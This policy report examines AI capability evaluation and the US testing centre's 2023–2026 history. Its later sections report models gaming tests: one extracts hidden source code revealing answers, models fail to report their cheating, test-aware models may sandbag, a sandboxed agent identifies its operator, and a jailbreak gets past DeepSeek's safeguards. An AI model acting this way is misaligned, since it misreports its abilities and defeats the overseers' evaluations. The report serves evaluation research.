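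Models may have already seen the questions in both commercial and dangerous-capability tests, and NIST's newer commercial work could help with this. In 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The procedures for keeping this data secret would be just as useful for hacking tasks, though the image questions would not.

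### Do general scores predict dangerous ones?

If a model's ordinary scores were a good guide to its dangerous abilities, commercial measurement would provide a warning system without special tests. There is some evidence that they are. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) combined language models' results on ordinary benchmarks into one measure of general capability and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Many safety scores correlated strongly with general capability, so a developer could pass off ordinary progress as progress on safety. More capable models also knew more that could help with weapons, and this correlation was strong too. The correlation was weak for some measures of bias and calibration.

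That study dealt mainly with models that answered questions, and agents have become much more important since. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a small but more recent comparison. The table shows scores in per cent, with three kinds of ordinary test listed above the two cyber tests.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
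| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking contests) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Mathematics scores are almost useless here as a warning. The four models are within three points of each other in mathematics, but their ExploitBench scores range from 21 to 57. On science questions GLM-5.2 is level with Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.8 scores nearly twice as high at writing exploits. PortBench is a much better guide and puts the four models in the same order as ExploitBench. The correlation with ExploitBench is about 0.9 for PortBench and 0.4 for the science questions. Four models are far too few to rely on either number, but the difference makes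 sense, because writing an exploit is a kind of programming and PortBench was still hard enough to separate the models.

PortBench is also one of CAISI's own benchmarks, and CAISI does not publish its tasks. The developer of GLM-5.2 had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on one of its own unpublished software benchmarks. That correction would help both buyers and risk testers. So the most useful commercial benchmark for risk purposes is probably a difficult, secret test of a skill close to the dangerous one. Such tests are also among the most expensive to write.

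A better benchmark removes only some of the error. Esposito and Zhang write a model's score as *s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*, where *q* is the quality the tester wants to measure, *ξ* is a systematic bias, *ε* is random noise and *B* is the validity of the benchmark. Raising *B* reduces the noise but leaves *ξ* unchanged. If a risk tester uses a programming score to estimate hacking ability, any consistent difference between those two skills is part of *ξ*, so adding programming questions would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the bias.

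CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but as capable in cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Britain's AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but only similar to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack. The release dates of these three comparison models span only about three months, so a general score would have given a reasonable first guess of GLM-5.2's cyber capability.

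### Two models that exceeded the trend

A few months can matter when a skill improves quickly. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow nearly threefold at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two models AISI tested, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

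A trend fitted to earlier hacking results therefore failed to predict the next ones. Software scores didn't give a much clearer warning. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, uses a similar method for programming tasks. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. Both figures are close to the cyber trend before the jump, which supports using software scores as a rough guide to hacking ability, but including Mythos Preview hardly changed the software estimate.

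The tests may account for part of the jump. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks can't measure the limit of its ability. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models mark a new trend or an isolated break.

A later version of Mythos Preview also did better than the one AISI tested first. It was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, succeeding in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other. A risk tester may need a new ranking for each internal version of a model, though a customer would hardly expect one. General scores can help testers decide which models to test first, but they aren't good enough to decide which ones can skip the security tests.

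### From a score to harm in the world

Dangerous-capability benchmarks are themselves only stand-ins for harm, and in biology the link between the two can be weak. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 difficult questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22% of the questions within their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. Taken alone, these results suggest that a novice might get better advice from a chatbot than from an expert.

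In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested what novices could do with such advice in a real laboratory. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience either to work with AI models from mid-2025 or to use only the internet. The participants were given tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

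Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so a single participant could have changed the order. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about ten percentage points in favour of the internet to about seven in favour of AI. The trial rules out a huge effect on completing the whole sequence, but AI could still have doubled a novice's chance of doing so. Other results pointed towards some benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and a pooled estimate put its success on a typical task at 1.4 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

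The two studies are compatible. A model may be able to explain why an experiment failed, but the person using it may ask the wrong question or contaminate the next sample. The novices apparently needed more than knowledge of what to do, so doubling question scores need not double the number who succeed. The models in the trial are more than a year old, and better ones might help more, particularly if they can use a photograph of the experiment to identify a mistake the user has missed.

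AISI's own studies found a larger effect on an earlier stage, planning. Non-experts with AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus than those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Writing a plan is more like answering a benchmark question than carrying out the plan is, which may explain much of the difference from the trial. A risk tester needs both results, because a skilled technician who lacks a plan might gain far more from AI than a novice who can't yet use the equipment.

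The knowledge tests were more useful when models did badly on them. A model that knew little virology could not have helped a novice much, so a low score was good evidence of low risk, but a high score doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous. Experts scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, and models have since far surpassed the experts' biology score. Such tests can therefore no longer provide much reassurance, and AISI itself considers knowledge far from enough to match the laboratory support that a PhD researcher gives. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 is narrower still, because it records whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

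Commercial research may be more useful here than commercial benchmarks. AISI and a government unit on the future of work ran a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks. A randomised productivity study needs recruitment, fair assignment to groups and a plan for dropouts, as Hong's trial did. An agency that had run ten such studies would still have to find a suitable laboratory and virologists, but it would know how many participants it needed to detect a small effect.

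Cyber test scores are a similarly imperfect guide to real-world harm. AISI's ranges represent small company networks without active defenders, and the model starts with network access, so success shows that it can take over a weak system once inside. AISI plans to add active defences, which should make the results easier to apply to better-protected organisations.

### Getting a model to do its best

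Elicitation depends partly on the prompt. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a short prompt from its developer that told it to give its explanation, answer and confidence.

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes a more systematic approach. METR used a set of development tasks to adjust the software around the model and give it the best chance of succeeding, then ran the improved agent on 76 separate test tasks. If METR had adjusted the software on the test tasks, the final score would have partly measured how well the software had been fitted to them. CAISI took the same precaution when it tested resistance to hijacking. It used development data to choose the most effective of 31 public attacks, then used that attack in the test.

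Refusals can also make a dangerous model look harmless. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its automated safety tests and found problems that included refusals and faults in tool use. A buyer may reasonably count a refusal as a failed task, but a risk tester has to ask what would happen if somebody got around it. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the external filters that developers normally add, but left the refusals learned in training in place. Its capability scores are therefore closer to an upper bound than a customer's would be, but a determined attacker could still get more out of the models.

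The largest difference may be in how much computing the tester allows. Until recently, this limit mattered little. AISI notes that older models lost track of long tasks or couldn't recover from errors, so extra computing rarely changed their results. Newer models can use the extra computing. The Decoder reports that when AISI varied the limit on seven benchmarks, success rates rose by up to 25%, with notable gains in cybersecurity and software development. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that a higher limit changes how fast frontier models seem to improve.

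AISI capped its trend measurements at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare models over time, and it says this understates what they can do. On the cyber ranges it has used up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks performance would probably keep improving with more. A low cap is sensible for ranking models, but an agency used to rankings may mistakenly keep it when testing whether a model could take over a network.

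### Repeated attempts

Product benchmarks usually report an average, but an attacker who can try again needs only one success. GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's cyber ranges in three of ten attempts. If its true chance of success is 30% each time and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A network's owner should therefore assume that such a model will get in, even though a buyer would call it unreliable.

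The calculation works only if the attempts are independent. A 30% average can also come from a model that always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the others, and ten attempts at each task would leave that model at 30%. The method in NIST's statistical guide can distinguish these cases, which a single average can't, because it separates a model's inconsistency on one question from differences between questions. In NIST's example, models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions but answered individual questions more consistently in one set than in the other. The more inconsistent a model is on the same task, the more an attacker gains by repeating it. NIST developed the method to measure products more precisely, but risk testers can also use it to measure this inconsistency.

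Failure is even harder to interpret. If a model fails all ten attempts, a ranking shows 0%, but this is weak evidence that an attacker with ten attempts would fail. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten about one time in 20 (solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.26), so at the usual 95% confidence level the tester can't rule out any rate up to 26%. At that rate, the model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next ten attempts.

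A tester needs 100 failures in a row to bring the upper bound on a model's success rate down to about 3%. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that takes 10 billion tokens for one model on one task. Few commercial tests would justify the cost, because a buyer rarely cares whether a product fails 80% of the time or 97%. The bound also applies only to the prompts and tools the tester used, so an attacker with a better method may have a higher success rate.

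### When the model cheats

A model can also get a high score without having the skill that the tester wanted to measure. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a programming task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

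| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. General scores were therefore a useful substitute when the more specialised test gave no usable result, though they would be more convincing if they had come from an independent laboratory. METR also notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

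Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat, and models did not reliably report it when asked. According to The Decoder, cheating rates in AISI's cyber tests ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with no clear link to how capable a model was. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model intends to deceive.

When a model reaches a test's goal by an unintended method, how to score the run depends on what the tester wants to know. In one CAISI test, GPT-4o had to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular software fault. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding. The run is a failure as a measure of skill at exploiting faults, but it still took the server offline, and the owner might not care how. A product tester can remove such runs and publish a corrected score, but a risk tester should also keep a record of them,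 because finding an unexpected way to reach a goal may itself be dangerous.

### When the model recognises the test

Developers want their models to rank well, so a product tester mostly has to worry about scores that are too high. In a risk test, the developer may prefer a low score, so the tester also has to worry about scores that are too low. A model that could tell it was being tested might perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would elsewhere. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) treats this as a current problem and argues that even full access to a model and its training logs would not solve it.

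METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, which shows that the model was aware of that environment but not that it hid any ability. METR took some comfort from how the model's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI could also detect something worse. Buyers would normally welcome a later model that appeared much better behaved, but METR would become more worried, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

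Disguising the test is also difficult. In April 2026 AISI placed an agent in a sandbox with some countermeasures to see what it could learn about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred its operator's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. AISI has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. A laboratory that only ranks products would have little reason to run either experiment.

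### Keeping the test isolated

CAISI used to let agents use the internet during its software benchmark to install the programs they needed, and the agents copied a few answers. An agent with the same internet access and a hacking task can do much more damage, and some cyber tests in 2026 reached real systems.

Cutting the internet connection stops agents from looking up solutions, which solves the product tester's problem. For a risk tester, it also removes something that real attackers have, so the model may look less capable than it is. A realistic test then needs copies of the websites and services an attacker would use, and a sandbox that can contain an agent trying to break into things. Inspect supplies much of the sandbox, but someone still has to build the copies and check that agents can't get out of them each time a more capable model arrives.

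## The record of the US testing centre, 2023 to 2026

The centre that assessed GLM-5.2 has had three names since 2023, and three people led it between April and August 2026. Its staff kept testing models for dangerous capabilities throughout. Supporters of commercial measurement can cite that continuity, and sceptics can cite how little the tests influenced the government. Both arguments are limited because the centre took up risk testing before its commercial mission.

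### Founded for safety inside a standards agency

The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. Its original jobs were to assess the risks of AI, publish safety benchmarks and bring outside organisations together in a consortium, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* describes its task as creating measures that companies could use to test their systems before launch. The institute was founded because of concern about risk, but its work was also meant to be useful to companies from the start.

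NIST gave the institute the first of the four assets, a standing institution. In 2024 the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by the end of the year it had tested OpenAI's o1 with its British counterpart. This supports the option version of the claim, since an agency that Congress created largely to serve commerce was housing a working risk tester in little more than a year. The government had to add a new unit to do this, so this is another case of layering.

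There is less evidence that NIST's earlier AI work supplied the tools. To study how an attacker could hijack an AI agent, the institute's team built a copy of Google's office software from scratch and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. The team described its first experiments in January 2025 and released improved code for other testers, according to slides NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee.

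The centre relied on agreements with developers in place of legal authority. According to the slides, such agreements provide access to models before and after release, a confidential exchange of results, and a waiver of the developer's terms of service so that testers can try to break a model's safeguards. An ordinary customer who tried this could lose their account.

In November 2024 the institute also began to chair a taskforce called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST assigned the taskforce areas including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattack, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The agreements, the taskforce and the first tests therefore all came before the institute had a commercial mission.

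### A commercial mission, with the risk tests kept

The institute's position became uncertain when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's order on AI. According to Capacity Media, Wired reported early that year that staff had been told to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in the systems they tested. On 3 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to limit anyone. In the same statement, Lutnick said CAISI would ensure that commercial systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

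The tasks Lutnick publicly announced still included the voluntary agreements and the evaluation of capabilities that could threaten national security. He added work on foreign models, international competition, and opposing foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. He dropped the word "safety" and instead justified the work on grounds of commercial success and national security. If the renaming did protect the team, the national security justification may have helped more than the commercial one.

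The new mandate may have narrowed the centre's work. NIST directs it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". NIST's examples don't include loss of human control, though the wording doesn't rule it out. The closest related work in NIST's *Careers at CAISI* is the Agent Security team's work on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by a method its designers didn't intend.

CAISI also took on new duties. In the March 2026 slides, the first of its five areas of focus is the spread and adoption of AI in the US economy. None of the five is about weapons or cyberattacks that AI might enable, though a later slide lists national security evaluations in cyber, chemistry and biology. That month CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, test AI products before agencies use them. It was also planning evaluation projects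 to lower the barriers to AI adoption in health care, finance and education. This work is commercial measurement in the sense used here, and it competes with risk testing for staff time. Neither the slides nor the careers page gives staff numbers by team, so outsiders can't tell how much time it takes.

Some of the work served both purposes. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model then complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models, a finding that is also useful to risk testers. In NIST's release, Lutnick used the evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates". CAISI probably made itself harder to close by giving its minister a result that pleased him about competition with China.

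### Three directors and three new agreements

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, says some officials had the same impression. Chris Fall, who served in the Department of Energy during Trump's first term, replaced him.

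On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part.

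This is the best evidence that CAISI was still testing for risk 11 months after "safety" was dropped from its name. Developers were willing to sign with it, and it had the staff and tools to complete a substantial number of tests. But NIST did not break down the 40 evaluations by year or type. Many could date from before the renaming, so the total doesn't show whether risk testing grew or shrank under the commercial label.

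Later in May the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation. The Wall Street Journal's sources said White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order. The agreements themselves may have remained in place, since in August Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still listed all three companies among those CAISI works with.

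### The order to stop publishing

In June, about a week after Trump signed an executive order on testing AI models, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had wanted model testing to give more weight to security. Other officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role, while White House advisers including the investor David Sacks warned that excessive testing by any agency could slow deployment. The Wall Street Journal reported all of this from unnamed sources. It also reported that CAISI continued to test models internally.

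The halt hurt CAISI's commercial work more than its risk work. Buyers can't use a product ranking they can't read, but a confidential report on a model's hacking ability can still inform the government. Risk testing also suffers, because outside researchers can no longer use the findings or catch mistakes in them. In the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was doing some of its most important work in private for the government, as a security agency would.

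The halt was not complete either. NIST published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, weeks after officials had told CAISI to stop. Z.ai had released the model on 16 June, and CAISI had finished assessing it on 8 July. The instruction may have covered only American models, or officials may have made an exception because the Action Plan asks for published evaluations of Chinese ones. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In late November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the newest item under news on the centre's web page.

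For that assessment, the team took 22 days to test a new model's general and hacking abilities, its handling of sensitive biological questions and its resistance to hijacking. CAISI needed nobody's permission because the model was free to download. The speed is good evidence of what the centre's staff and tools could still do, but little evidence of how quickly the centre could get access to an unreleased American model.

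### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In 2026 the administration made decisions about dangerous capabilities when it restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, then delayed and approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, CAISI had only a marginal part in these decisions. It seems to have tested the restricted Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Politico named seven officials who took part in the first White House discussions about Mythos, and none of them worked at CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

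Two of the seven, Lutnick and an under secretary, were from the Commerce Department and could have brought CAISI's results into the discussions. Transformer nonetheless concludes that the evaluations had little influence, and attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president. This is a journalist's judgement about private meetings and could be wrong about how much a test result affected someone's opinion.

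Transformer also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic credited Britain's AISI with finding several vulnerabilities in these models, but credited CAISI with none. CAISI may have found less, or its findings may have stayed private, since its agreements provide for confidential exchange of results.

Membership in the TRAINS taskforce did not guarantee access to models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is a member, but according to IFP it still lacked access to Mythos weeks after the alarm. The taskforce can share what its chair has learned, but it can't make a company give each member a model.

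By this point three of the assets existed to a useful degree. The country had a testing institution with contacts at five developers, and Transformer describes its staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They included the head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models. But no company or federal agency had a legal duty to act on what the staff found. This is a discouraging result for the option version, because the government already had a tester when it needed one but gave part of the job to a new group.

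### A new name and a vacant post

Fall resigned in the summer after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director and was still filling both posts in November. The centre officially reports to the head of NIST, so Raman now reports to himself. A director with no other job might have been able to resist, or at least make public, the request, described by the Associated Press, to report informally to the White House.

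NIST had begun using the name CAISSI by 30 September, when it updated the careers page. The page listed six teams, including one for cyberattack and one for chemistry and biology, and none was hiring. The only advertised way to join the centre was a research fellowship with the Applied Systems team, run by the National Academies. That team does the centre's most commercial work, testing AI in everyday use and running uplift studies of productivity. Six months earlier, NIST had asked its advisory committee how to recruit AI researchers faster.

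Meanwhile, in October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said on television that the government would not simply wait for companies to report on their own tests, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside security auditors could report to company boards and that officials could check compliance. The centre could write the auditors' methods and check their results, or the government could bypass it again.

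### NIST's other AI measurement

NIST does most of its commercial AI measurement in a different part of the agency, the Information Technology Laboratory. Two NIST programmes that grew or changed in 2026 could plausibly have helped risk testers.

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST presented its new consortium of outside organisations as part of an effort to create "safe and trustworthy" AI. NIST wanted the members to help build a new science of measurement, particularly for the most advanced systems. When NIST (2026) renamed the consortium in May 2026, it reused the sentence about measurement science almost word for word, but left out "safe and trustworthy" and the emphasis on the most advanced systems.

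Five of the six task groups deal with general matters such as draft standards for testing, templates for documenting data, and the reliability of language models used in intelligence analysis. The sixth, on chemical and biological security, will share ideas about testing methods. NIST described this group as "restarting", so its work had evidently lapsed. In July, NIST expected the whole consortium to resume work "in earnest" in August, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*. The same page gives the only paragraph members may use to describe the consortium in public, which includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium. Members must also send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. Under these rules, outsiders may not hear much about what the groups produce.

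The other programme is the AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST launched in July 2026. Organisations can submit unpublished datasets, each with a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment, so that nobody can train a model on the answers, and publishes the scores on a leaderboard. The first three tasks use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). At launch, only one model had results. NIST plans four phases and aims eventually to offer hundreds of tests, with enough security for sensitive but unclassified government data. NIST (2026) gives no dates for the later phases.

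NIST promised this public leaderboard weeks after White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing. Officials were apparently content for NIST to rank models on microscope images but wanted control over anything related to cyberattacks. So in 2026 the agency could do commercial measurement without the political risk that came with its security tests.

### What reached the risk testers

Public records show only a little passing from either programme to the centre.

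| | Consortium | AI Technology Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | No sign of transfers | No sign of transfers |
| Data | A contract through which the centre may obtain members' private benchmarks | Secret image collections, none about weapons or hacking |
| Tools and methods | Research on testing for chemical and biological misuse, done under the safety name | Procedures for keeping test data secret, with no known use by the centre |

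The consortium's contract is a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard form for joint research between a federal laboratory and outside organisations. NIST's slides list it among the agreements that give CAISI private benchmarks and data. The contract is valuable because negotiating separately with each of more than 290 members would take years. The slides don't identify any benchmark that came from the consortium, but they do name organisations that supply the centre under similar agreements, including METR, RAND and SecureBio. RAND and SecureBio work on security and biological threats, so their contributions come from risk research.

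The consortium's research came earlier. NIST reported that at a meeting held under the consortium's original name, members presented work on how to assess a model's chemical and biological capabilities, describe the threat and design the test. This work is directly useful to risk testers, but it is hardly a by-product of commercial measurement, because NIST had set up the consortium to make AI safe.

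The centre has found most of its specialist help elsewhere. In 2025 it selected Signature Science, a contractor, to help test models' chemical and biological capabilities before release, under an agreement worth up to $3 million. It built some of its private benchmarks for the DeepSeek evaluation with universities and other federal agencies. TRAINS gives it access to experts at the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, among others.

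None of this rules out informal help. Engineers in the same agency talk to each other, and a conversation about a scoring fault leaves no public trace. The AI Technology Evaluation is also so new that in 2026 it had produced little that risk testers could use. But citing NIST as proof of the by-product version would require at least one named tool, dataset or employee that moved from commercial to risk testing, and the public record contains none.

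### Did the commercial label protect the team?

The case that commercial measurement helped build the centre's capacity to test for catastrophic risk rests mainly on timing. The administration disliked the word "safety" and renamed the AI Safety Institute it had inherited. A year later the centre still had cyber and biology specialists, and it had agreements with five developers, up from two. Transformer's two sources said that testing had continued as before. The centre would plausibly have fared worse under its old name.

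The consortium kept "AI Safety Institute" in its name until May 2026, almost a year longer than the centre did, and seems to have done very little for much of that time, while the centre stayed busy under its new name. The comparison is rough, because the centre had paid staff and agreements with developers, while the consortium depended on volunteers from its member organisations. FedScoop also found the consortium's activities unclear from the beginning, so its problems may have started before the change of government.

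Other explanations for the centre's survival fit just as well. It produced assessments of Chinese models that the Commerce Secretary liked, and OpenAI supported it. Growing alarm about cyberattacks in 2026 gave the government a reason to want risk tests, whatever they were called. Lutnick's announcement had also openly kept the security work, which would be surprising if the aim was to disguise it.

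The setbacks of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the idea that a commercial label protects the centre. As far as the reporting shows, Burns lost his post because he had worked for Anthropic, and CAISI had to stop publishing because security officials wanted more control over model testing. Few of the people involved were trying to end government testing of dangerous models. A commercial label might reassure someone who thinks risk testing will burden industry, but it offers no protection against a rival agency that wants the work. It may even help the rival, which can argue that a body with a mission to promote industry should not be judging threats to national security. The section on AI threats in the White House's June national security memo mentioned security officials but not CAISI.

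Critics therefore have good grounds for saying that the government bypassed the centre, but weaker grounds for blaming commercial measurement. The centre had no legal authority under its original name either. Its position in the Commerce Department, which dates from 2023, probably mattered more. Being inside NIST let the centre start quickly and deal easily with companies, but it also separated the centre from the people who decide on threats to national security. Some lawmakers have since discussed moving it to a different department.

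### A better test of the by-product version

The centre's record cannot show whether commercial measurement produces the capacity for risk testing, because the centre had that capacity before it took on commercial duties. At most, the record could show whether those duties helped or hindered an existing team, and even that would require figures for staff time and completed risk tests before and after June 2025.

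A fair test would start with a group that does only commercial measurement and later gets a risk-testing job. The Information Technology Laboratory may provide such a test. In August 2026 it was running the new leaderboard and its older evaluation programmes while NIST sought comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST's draft guide to designing tests for particular uses. If the laboratory's engineers later adapt the closed test environment for hacking tasks, NIST could make a first estimate of the transfer rate by recording how many months of work they reused and how many they had to add.

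## Legal authority: what statutes, orders and bills provide

NIST could adapt its closed test environment for hacking tasks without a new law, but it would still have to persuade developers to submit their models. Forcing developers to submit a model or delay its release requires legal authority. Whether commercial measurement leads to that authority therefore depends on the laws officials have used so far and those legislators propose.

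### What NIST's statutes allow

Subsection (b) of NIST's main statute, 15 U.S.C. 272, authorizes the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to keep the national standards of measurement, help industry improve its products and sign research contracts. NIST also coordinates public-sector conformity assessment with the private sector's, a task Congress added in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 to reduce duplication. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, federal laboratories can sign cooperative research agreements, such as the one used for NIST's AI consortium.

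Congress gave NIST specific AI tasks in 2020. Under 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, NIST had to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and it may set up testbeds, including ones that examine what makes AI systems fail or leaves them open to attack. NIST may therefore already run a hacking test on a model that a developer has lent it. But these statutes do not let it compel access to a model, set a capability threshold that binds a company, or stop a release.

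Measurement law can limit regulation. In 2014 Congress told NIST to support voluntary cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure. Under 15 U.S.C. 272(e), federal, state and local agencies can't use information that firms share for this work to regulate those firms. A similar clause in a law on AI testing would encourage developers to cooperate, but it could stop a regulator from acting on what the testers found.

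A voluntary standard can become binding if a regulator adopts it, and the 1995 act tells federal agencies to use private consensus standards where practical. But the regulator must already have the power to make the rule, and no federal agency has general power over the release of AI models.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic first released Mythos to selected organisations. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for early access. The framework was to work as follows:

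1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The Director of the NSA decides, using a threshold based on the classified benchmark.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order sets no minimum period, so a developer could offer two days and still comply. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 took 22 days, which would fit into the window only if the developer allowed most of it. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

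Commerce has a consulting role, through NIST, in developing the benchmark and framework. NIST's director isn't among the officials whom the order requires the NSA's director to consult for the decision on an individual model. The law firm Ropes & Gray says the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST is significant. It also points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards.

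Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ruling this out was a political choice. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. A later draft gave the government 90 days, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. A mandatory review would have needed a statute anyway, because a president can direct agencies by order but generally can't impose new duties on private companies that way.

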